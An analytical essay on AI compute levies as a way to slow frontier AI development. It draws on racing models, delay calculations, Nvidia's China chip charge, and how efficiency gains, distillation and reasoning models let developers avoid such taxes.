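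Reducing the rewards for being first does more than raising the cost of compute, because those rewards don't cancel out. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* favours sharing the prize or making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also recommend reducing first-mover advantages, though they doubt that governments have good tools for it. In their model of two companies choosing when to release a product, competition can also cause too much delay, because each company hopes to learn from the other's mistakes.

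A tax on the winner's profits would come closer to this than a compute levy. In the contest that Jensen and colleagues model, a 20 percent tax on the prize makes compute 25 percent more expensive relative to the prize, as a 25 percent levy does. Unlike the levy, it also makes the developers' own losses from a disaster 25 percent larger relative to the prize, which gives them reason to put a larger share of their compute into safety. The drawback is that the government collects nothing until somebody has won.

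### Does a levy help the richest developer?

In the simple contest, a percentage levy doesn't change any company's chance of winning, because it raises everyone's costs in proportion. The common objection that large companies can afford a levy and small ones can't is therefore wrong in this case. The result holds even if some companies pay less for chips than others or have fixed cash budgets. Under a 25 percent levy, a start-up with $10 billion to spend and Google would both get 20 percent less compute for their money.

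A fixed charge per unit of compute helps the weaker company. Suppose one of two rivals makes its own chips and pays $1 per unit, while the other pays $1.40. Their chances of winning are 58 and 42 percent. A charge of $1 per unit raises their costs to $2.00 and $2.40, so the second company pays 20 percent more than the first instead of 40 percent more, and their chances become 55 and 45 percent.

The objection is right when a company needs a minimum amount of compute to compete at all. If the five companies that each expect $4 billion from the contest must first spend $3 billion on compute to build a model good enough to enter, each expects a profit of $1 billion. A 25 percent levy raises the cost of entry to $3.75 billion, and all five stay. A 50 percent levy raises it to $4.5 billion, more than the contest is worth to them, so one leaves. The remaining four then each expect $6.25 billion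 before the cost of entry and $1.75 billion after it, which is 75 percent more profit than they expected without the levy.

Large developers might therefore support a levy that they expect to drive a competitor out. They could also have a better motive. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may welcome common rules because these reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. In this example, exempting the first $3 billion of each developer's compute would keep all five in the race. A flat annual fee of $2 billion per company would push one out without making any further compute more expensive.

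A levy that covers only some rivals has a much larger effect on who wins. If two equal companies compete and only one pays a 25 percent levy, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 percent. It cuts its compute by 21 percent, while its untaxed rival cuts by only 1 percent. Gan similarly concludes that one developer voluntarily slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. If two countries are racing, a levy in only one of them mostly changes which country is ahead.

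### Are fewer rivals safer?

If a levy does push companies out, most of the models predict a safer race. In Gan's model, more companies make the race more dangerous because each one adds a rival whose prize the others can take, and each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

| Companies racing | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Months to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
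|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

In Gan's model, going from five companies to four changes nothing, because four already race as fast as the model allows, but going from three to two makes a large difference. Gan assumes here that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the total still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculates.

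Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. With enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. Staying out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe that its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

But a levy also leaves companies with less to spend on safety, which in their model can raise the risk when few companies are racing. If it reduced the field from five companies to two, having fewer competitors would make the race safer, but continuing to tax the remaining two could make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita's co-author Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News that the best answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that are left.

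*Racing to the Precipice* contains an exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety (μ = 6), and enmity is 0.5, then the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. Frontier developers publish test scores for each new model and hire each other's staff, so they probably know too much about one another for this exception to apply.

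A levy could also weaken a trailing company without driving it out of the race. That would widen the leader's advantage, with two opposing effects on safety. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a leader that is further ahead takes more care. The trailing company may take less care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead. Which effect matters more depends on who can cause a catastrophe. If only the winner can, a trailing company's carelessness is harmless unless that company catches up. If a company can lose control of a system during training, as many researchers fear, a careless company is dangerous even when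 it has no chance of winning.

Removing every rival would not by itself make development safe. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a single dominant developer makes safety nearly certain, partly because the prize is the same size however capable the winning system is. They acknowledge the result could fail if developers also value greater capability for its own sake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater capability brings greater profits, and a company with no serious competitor keeps advancing until the next step adds more risk than profit.

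## How much delay would a given rate buy?

In the simple contest, a levy makes every developer buy less compute, but they all keep racing. It delays the race because developers reach each level of compute later than they otherwise would. If compute grows steadily, a short calculation converts a tax rate into a delay.

Suppose compute use multiplies by *g* every year. A permanent levy at rate *t* divides it by (1 + *t*)ᵉ, where *e* is the elasticity. Growth makes up for that division after *d* years, when

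*g*ᵈ = (1 + *t*)ᵉ.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

*d* = *e* × ln(1 + *t*) ÷ ln(*g*).

If the elasticity of demand for compute is 1, a 100 percent levy halves compute use. If use would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the levy delays that growth by about nine months.

The answer depends on which compute is counted. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Compute for training frontier language models has grown faster, at 5-fold a year since 2020.

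| Levy | All chips sold, elasticity 1 | Frontier training, elasticity 0.5 | Frontier training, elasticity 1 | Frontier training, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| 1% | 4 days | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 38 days | 11 days | 22 days | 43 days |
| 100% | 9 months | 2.6 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 300% | 18 months | 5 months | 10 months | 21 months |

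A 0.1 percent oversight charge would delay frontier training by a few hours. Delaying it by several months would require a rate of around 100 percent, and efficiency gains could shorten even that delay.

The same levy causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly, and growth in frontier training compute may slow soon. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has increased about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach roughly nine months by about 2027, after which extending them would no longer be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a 100 percent levy would cause a delay of 6.5 months instead of 5.

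### Why a constant rate does not flatten the curve

A constant levy sets developers back once, by the number of days in the table, and they then advance as fast as before. On a chart where each step up the axis multiplies compute by ten, steady growth is a straight line, and the levy lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

The difference matters because delay is more useful at some times than at others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof calls the most useful time a critical window, when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the danger but has not yet reached it. Delaying the start of the window by six months is of limited use if developers then pass through it at the old speed.

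The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) can show how little a constant levy might slow the passage from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's racing model, compute doubles every six months and the passage takes 18 months at full speed. The pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. More capable models also speed up the research, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about 3 of the 18 months.

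Suppose a 100 percent levy halves research compute from the first day. At any given capability and date, progress is then 71 percent as fast as it would be without the levy, and the whole period takes 22 months instead of 18. Almost all of the four extra months come in the first half. The second half takes only 11 days longer, because by then compute has had longer to grow.

A levy keeps growth slower only if its rate keeps rising. Suppose a government wants to cut annual growth in frontier training compute from 5-fold to 2.24-fold, so that developers need two years to make one year's usual progress. With an elasticity of 1, the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price must also rise 2.24-fold each year. The levy would be 124 percent after one year, 400 percent after two and about 1,000 percent after three. Developers would fall six months further behind each year, for a total delay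 of 18 months after three years.

A fixed charge per operation would do some of this automatically, because it would make up more of the total price as computing got cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Once the charge made up nearly all of the total price, those gains would hardly lower it. With an elasticity of 1, growth in frontier training would then settle at about 3.4-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

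A constant rate can also slow the growth of compute if it leaves developers with less money to reinvest. Suppose each year's compute brings in just enough money to buy 2.5 times as much the next year. A 10 percent levy reduces that to 2.27 times, so developers fall another 38 days behind every year, or about six months after five years.

Actual developers are only partly in this position. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of compute at Anthropic and OpenAI to both revenue and outside funding, and investors could replace some of the money a levy took. Felipecalerof suggests that a long slowdown could also reinforce itself through hardware, because chipmakers improve partly through experience and large orders, and years of weaker demand would slow that improvement.

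### What slower compute growth would do to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a change in compute affects AI capability. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

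Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Since compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies a simple rule:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute).

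Halving compute growth also halves growth in time horizon, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 5-fold to 2.24-fold a year counts as half. If researchers' work is counted as well as compute, halving compute growth alone still cuts growth in time horizon by about 45 percent.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks 50 percent of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. These delays are far longer than those in the levy table because the projected slowdown lasts, and each milestone is delayed by more than the one before.

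A constant levy does not change the growth rate of compute, so under the same equations it would not change the growth rate of time horizon. It would delay each milestone by about as long as it delayed compute, once the quality of algorithms had adjusted to the smaller number of experiments. Until then the delay would be shorter, because developers would keep the methods they had already discovered.

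To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. With compute and time horizon both on logarithmic scales, a single straight line explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared. They don't consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the benefit of compute seemed to level off somewhat at the high end. If the levelling off is real, slower compute growth would cause even longer delays.

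The larger uncertainty is whether experiments, and therefore compute, limit progress in algorithms, as these forecasts assume. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If that happened, a compute levy would cause much less delay than the forecasts suggest.

### What do buyers already pay?

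AI companies already pay far more for chips than the chips cost to make. Nvidia, the largest seller, reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its products cost about $25 for every $100 in sales, so buyers paid roughly four times the production cost, the same as if the chips were sold at cost with a 300 percent levy. After research and other running costs, Nvidia kept $67 of each $100 as operating profit.

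Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Developers and cloud companies will therefore pay a great deal for compute, but revenue alone doesn't show how much more they would have bought at a lower price.

Because of the markup, a levy might also cause no delay for a while. Nvidia told investors in August that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints". When factories cannot make more chips, the price depends on what buyers will pay for the available supply. Suppose buyers will pay $100 for each of those chips and a chip costs $25 to make. Under a 100 percent levy, buyers will still pay only $100 in total, so the seller has to cut its price to $50, which is still above its cost. The government collects the other $50, and developers receive as many chips as before.

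A levy that comes out of the chipmaker's profit is close to ideal for a government that wants revenue, but it fails to slow AI, at least until lower profits discourage chipmakers from expanding production. Felipecalerof makes the related point that demand may stay above supply even during a slowdown, because the industry is already short of compute.

Nvidia's response to recent cost increases suggests how a seller with such margins behaves. The company forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its cost per $100 of sales would rise from about $25 to between $28 and $29, and Nvidia would take the increase out of its profit instead of raising prices enough to preserve its margin. It still expects revenue to grow from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion, although part of that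 growth comes from an extra week in the quarter.

*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's servers will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Some current sales may therefore be early purchases to avoid the increase. Even after prices rise, the effect on sales may be hard to see. With an elasticity of 1, a 15 percent price rise would cut purchases by 13 percent, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up for that in eight weeks.

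Past prices do suggest a rough upper limit on elasticity. The computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold. If cheaper computing were the only reason for the growth, the elasticity would be

ln(2.5) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 2.3.

AI has also become more useful and attracted more investment, which would have raised sales even at constant prices, so the true elasticity is probably lower. At an elasticity of 2.3, a 100 percent levy would delay chip purchases by about 21 months, which is how long the price of computing takes to halve. The delays in the table for an elasticity of 2 are therefore close to the most a levy could achieve, if the past is a guide.

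Developers could pass some of a levy on to their customers, whose response is also uncertain. Felipecalerof notes that business customers can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. This limits how much developers can charge for AI services before customers leave. Felipecalerof also says that nobody can be very confident about how strongly demand for hardware responds to price.

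### The American charge on chips for China

The closest thing to a real levy on AI compute is the US government's charge on sales of Nvidia's chips to China. In April 2025 the government stopped these sales because it feared the chips would help China develop advanced AI and military technology. In August it allowed Nvidia and its rival AMD to resume selling two less powerful chips, the H20 and the MI308, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. About four months later it agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent.

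Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 how he and President Trump had arrived at the higher figure. Trump asked for 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales, Huang suggested 15 and they settled on 25 (quoted in Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nobody in this account estimated the harm a chip might do, which a corrective tax would require, or the cost of supervising its use.

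Critics argued from the start that the government was confusing money with security by imposing the charge. They said it shouldn't sell permission to export dangerous chips and had no security reason to restrict safe ones. "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue," said Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States, and Huang himself described the 25 percent as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the 15 percent arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

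The legal basis was doubtful too. Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15 percent payment. Tim Teter, the company's top lawyer, saw no legal basis for it and later told Congress he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, according to *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (News Made Clear, 2026). The administration then devised a 25 percent tariff, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026). A tariff is a tax on imports, so it can apply only to chips that enter the United States before going on to China.

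The charge has raised very little. Huang testified that Nvidia had never paid the government any fee or share of revenue before the 25 percent fee, so the 15 percent rate raised nothing from the larger of the two companies. Even if Nvidia had paid 15 percent of its H20 sales under the new licences, which were about $60 million, the government would have received only about $9 million.

The charge on the H200 has not raised much more. The government licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 of the chips, but in July 2026 a senior official told Congress there had been "minimal exports", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*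 (2026). That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the 25 percent charge can have raised no more than about $220 million in the quarter. Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left behind is worth $100 billion a year, and the same charge on sales of that size would raise $25 billion.

The rate doesn't explain the poor sales. Chinese officials at first blocked imports of the H200 and then let in small quantities. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Beijing approving deliveries one at a time. Because both governments limited the quantity, a different charge would not have changed it much, so the episode provides no estimate of elasticity. China also had slightly more access to American chips under the charge than under the earlier ban, because the US government made the charge a condition of lifting the ban.

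Chinese companies have other ways to get American computing power. Customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to July, counting all product types and delivery locations. This is almost nine times the maximum possible value of the H200 sales. Some Chinese companies remotely use data centres in other countries, a practice Washington has been restricting since mid-November. A charge on chips shipped to China would not cover that compute.

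In *Taxing AI to serve public good*, O'Neil (2025) treated the 15 percent fee as a demonstration of how a tax on AI inputs could work. Nvidia never paid that fee, so the later testimony is better evidence. Huang agreed to 25 percent and said he would pay the same on more advanced chips, which suggests that a seller with high margins will accept a substantial charge to keep a market. A 25 percent charge on revenue equals a 33 percent levy on what the seller keeps.

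Huang also said that a 50 percent charge would make it very difficult to profit. At Nvidia's average costs, $100 of sales would leave about $17 of profit after a $50 charge, $25 in production costs and $8 in other running costs. Nvidia's margins on sales to China may be lower than average, but Huang also had a reason to exaggerate, because he was explaining why he had bargained for a lower rate.

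### Who would respond more than the table suggests?

A levy could cause longer delays if developers depend on lenders. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable. Nvidia said in its August filing that developers and the smaller cloud companies want much more compute than they can finance, because they lack the credit ratings to borrow on good terms.

Borrowing can magnify the effect of a levy. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion from customers and spends $3 billion on the compute that serves them, leaving $2 billion. Lenders will lend it four times that, so it has $10 billion for research compute. A 10 percent levy raises the cost of serving customers to $3.3 billion, leaving $1.7 billion, and lenders now lend only $6.8 billion. The developer then has $8.5 billion in total, which buys $7.7 billion worth of research compute after the levy.

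Research compute falls by 23 percent instead of the 9 percent that an elasticity of 1 would give. The delay to frontier training grows from 22 days to 58. A larger levy could stop lenders from lending at all, which would force the developer to abandon most of its plans.

Two things limit this effect. Chipmakers have a reason to help customers who run short of money, because most of the price of each extra chip is profit. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned data-centre site in Ohio, and it held $99 billion of investments in other companies in July. The delay at the frontier also depends on which company reaches it first. If a levy delayed OpenAI by a year and Google by a month, the first model at a given level of capability might arrive only a month late.

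A levy on research compute alone could reduce that compute more than a levy on all compute would, even during a chip shortage. Suppose factories can supply 100 units of compute, research and customer services use 50 each, and developers spend a fixed amount on each use, including any levy. A 100 percent levy on both uses halves the price sellers receive, and research still gets 50 units. If the levy applies only to research, developers move chips to customer services. The price sellers receive falls by a quarter, services use about 67 units and research gets about 33.

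With frontier training compute growing 5-fold a year, losing a third of it would set research back by about three months. The levy on both uses would cause no delay. Felipecalerof favours taxing all research compute rather than just final training runs, because final runs use only about a tenth of that compute and most new algorithms come from experiments. The tax would rise steeply above a threshold, so small companies would not pay it.

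Developers would then have a strong reason to report research compute as compute used to serve customers. Felipecalerof proposes checking their figures by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute a company owns, but admits that a dishonest developer could overstate the amount subtracted.

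## Can developers reach the same capability with less taxed compute?

The delay estimates so far assume that a developer that loses half its compute has to wait until growth makes up the loss. It would wait less if it could reach the same capability another way. Developers already train models more efficiently, train small models on the answers of large ones, and let models run longer on each question. Each of these methods avoids a different tax base.

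### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, for example by improving the network's design or choosing better training text. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the compute needed to match its capability falls 10-fold a year. Next year, training an equally capable model would take 10²⁵ operations, and a fixed charge per operation would collect a tenth as much. If the levy applied only to runs above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would collect nothing from that run.

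The compute needed to reach the same capability falls about 10-fold each year, according to the best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter that reviews the published estimates. The newsletter gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold because few developers disclose their training compute and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, near the low end of the estimates.

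The cost of using AI is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

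This 13-fold figure measures prices, so it reflects cheaper chips and price competition as well as efficiency. Cheaper chips explain little of the fall, though, because chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.5-fold a year. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

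Efficiency gains shorten the delay that a levy causes, because developers make up lost ground in two ways at once. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *h*, then

*d* = *e* × ln(1 + *t*) ÷ (ln *g* + ln *h*),

where *d* is the delay in years, *t* the levy rate and *e* the elasticity. The table applies this to a 100 percent levy, with an elasticity of 1 and frontier training compute growing 5-fold a year.

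| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run needs a tenth of the compute | Delay caused by the levy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 months |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.1 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 1.5 months |

The shorter delays assume that efficiency improves just as fast when developers have less compute. Researchers disagree about whether it would.

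### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

According to an influential 2024 estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements responsible. They took a small modern language model, reversed its improvements one by one, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Including published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

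Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes with two designs, the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's summary. They extended these trends to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save more compute at larger scale.

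If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from developers using more compute to get more out of a few old ones. A levy that limited compute would limit those gains too, and the delay in the table would be close to 5 months. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. Limits would also make new ideas harder to recognise, since an idea that is very important at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

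The evidence for this is limited. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷, but they project the trends up to 10²³, 100,000 times more than they tested. They also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and Epoch AI points to a recent year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Developers could avoid a levy more easily with better data than with a design that needs large-scale compute. But they increasingly produce data by running other models, and a levy on all operations would tax that too.

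A government might raise the charge per operation as efficiency improved. To keep the tax on a given capability constant, it would have to raise the charge as fast as the compute needed for that capability fell, perhaps 10-fold a year. It would also need an agreed index of efficiency, which Gundlach and colleagues show would be hard to find. By their calculation, the same series of modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Developers would lobby for the comparison with transformers, because it would keep the charge from rising.

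### Training a small model on a large one's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI reports that an early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and was trained with only 3 percent as much compute. At that ratio, the student of a $1 billion teacher would cost $30 million. A 100 percent levy on training would add $1 billion to the cost of the teacher and $30 million to the cost of the student, and customers may only ever use the student.

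If one company trains both the teacher and the student in one country, it still pays the levy on the teacher's expensive training run. It pays nothing on that run if it trained the teacher abroad or before the levy began, or if a competitor trained the teacher. The 2023 hackathon plan's charge for building on an existing model would not close this gap. A student is a new model, not a modified copy of its teacher, so its developer would pay the levy only on a small model.

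Taxing a teacher model's output would raise very little. If a developer needs 10 billion tokens of that output to train a student model, at $10 per million tokens, the text costs $100,000 and a 10 percent tax adds $10,000. A law could instead tax the developer on a share of the compute used to train the teacher, but inspectors would have to know where the student's training text came from, and the same training run could be taxed ten times if ten student models were trained on one teacher's output.

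Distillation is less useful to a developer that wants to be the first to reach a new level of capability. Somebody has to train the teacher, and Epoch AI points out that a student does not take its developer past the highest level anyone has already reached. Efficiency measures that count only the student's compute therefore understate how much compute a developer would need to advance the frontier.

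Distillation helps others catch up, which matters for the danger that builds up while capable models are in use. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A levy collected at data centres would not cover these models, and a levy on every graphics card would mostly tax people who play video games.

### Giving a model longer to think

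A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more when the model answers. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and users pay for those extra tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models has the same benefit as using 10 times more compute in the main stage of training, but with much higher inference costs.

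Whether a developer spends more on training a model or on running it depends partly on what the government taxes. Suppose a developer expects to complete 4.5 billion tasks over a model's lifetime. It can reach the quality its customers want by spending $1 billion on training and 10 cents on each task, or $100 million on training and 30 cents on each task. Both options cost $1.45 billion in total, so without a tax the developer is indifferent.

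| Levy | Added cost with the large training run | Added cost with the small run and longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on training | $100 million | $10 million |
| 10% on inference | $45 million | $135 million |
| 10% on both | $145 million | $145 million |

A levy on training encourages the developer to choose the small run, which cuts the government's revenue from $100 million to $10 million. A token tax encourages the developer to train a larger model that needs fewer reasoning tokens, which is the opposite of what people worried about the next frontier model want. Only a levy on all compute avoids favoring either approach.

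Moving compute from training to inference does not remove the danger either. A model that is harmless at 30 cents a task may be able to do something dangerous for a user who spends $3,000. The boundary between training and inference is also hard to enforce. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model attempts the same problems many times and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful attempts. Most of that work looks like inference, and a developer taxed only on training would have a strong incentive to classify it as inference.

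### Would a tax speed up efficiency research?

Efficiency research pays by reducing the compute bill, so its reward depends on the size of that bill. If the price elasticity of demand for compute is 1, a levy leaves the total bill unchanged, and a method that saves 10 percent is worth as many dollars as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 100 percent levy raises both the bill and the reward by 41 percent. At an elasticity of 2, the same levy halves the bill and the reward. A levy therefore encourages efficiency research most when it has the smallest direct effect on compute use.

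The best-known evidence that prices affect what people invent comes from energy. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994. He found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices led to about 3.5 percent more patenting in energy technologies in the long run. More than half of the effect came within five years.

If the AI industry responded in the same way, a levy that doubled the price of compute would increase efficiency research by about 27 percent. Suppose progress speeds up in proportion, so that a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency becomes 4-fold. The extra gains would make up for a halving of compute in a little over two years. If efficiency already improves 10-fold a year, this would take about 13 months. After that, developers could build more capable AI than if there had been no levy, and they would keep the new methods even if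 the levy were repealed.

A levy on AI compute would probably have a weaker effect. Popp counted patents rather than savings, and found that existing knowledge mattered as well as price. AI developers already spend so much on compute that they have had a strong reason to economise for years. Testing ideas for more efficient training also takes chips, which the levy would make more expensive, whereas testing a more efficient furnace takes little fuel. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A levy would reduce the number of large tests developers could afford.

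The other common piece of evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the performance of American models at much lower cost. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American limits on chip exports, which tightened from 2022, pushed Chinese developers to economise on compute. DeepSeek's methods included using only part of the model's network for each token and compressing the data the model keeps in memory as it works. In its separate review of environmental policy, the paper cites the Porter hypothesis, the idea that market incentives to protect the environment make companies more efficient and competitive.

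DeepSeek's success does not show that the limits caused its efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, any developer that reaches it six months after the leader needs about a third as much, and even less if it distils the leader's model. Companies without limits also became more efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade* itself reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold. A limit on quantity also gives a stronger incentive than most taxes, because a company that cannot buy another chip at any price has more reason to economise than one that pays 10 percent extra.

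Efficiency also did not fully offset the effect of the limits. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### A proposal that wants efficiency to rise

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, aims to speed up efficiency gains in order to cut AI's emissions and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. It proposes that a public body give each large AI company free allowances every year for the electricity it uses on inference. A company that needs less than its allowances cover could sell the rest, and one that needs more would have to buy them. The proposal leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on it would damage research.

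Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses fewer operations under this scheme than without it. In their model, operations improve performance with diminishing returns, and each one costs a constant *a*. If an allowance for one operation sells for *b*, every operation effectively costs *a* + *b*, because using an allowance means not selling it. In one version of the model, the company uses 29 percent fewer operations when *b* equals *a*. But the proof assumes that technology is fixed, although the scheme is meant to improve it.

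The allowances cover electricity, so a company that halves the electricity it uses per operation can perform twice as many operations with the same allowances. If it also gets the same answer from half the operations, it can do four times as much useful work. Electricity use has not risen, so the scheme still serves anyone concerned about emissions, but it works against the aim of slowing AI because it gives developers an incentive to become more capable within the limit.

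The formula for handing out allowances adds to the problem because it multiplies the number of operations a company already performs by a benchmark for power per operation. A company that grows therefore receives more allowances, and the total rises with the industry unless the public body tightens the benchmark. Helping smaller companies to compete would also add rivals to the race, and in most of the racing models more rivals mean greater danger. Bornstein and Bedi disagree, because they regard the concentration of AI in a few companies as a safety risk in itself.

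### Can researchers replace compute?

A developer facing a levy could also hire more researchers to design better experiments, so that it could run fewer of them. How much developers would replace compute with researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per researcher falls when compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to wages.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily developers can replace one with the other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The simpler of its two models gives 2.58. At that value, a 100 percent levy would cut compute per researcher by 83 percent as developers replaced chips with people. The other model assumes research depends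 on experiments close in size to the largest existing models, and gives a value of about zero. Developers could then replace almost no compute with people, so a levy would slow their research much more.

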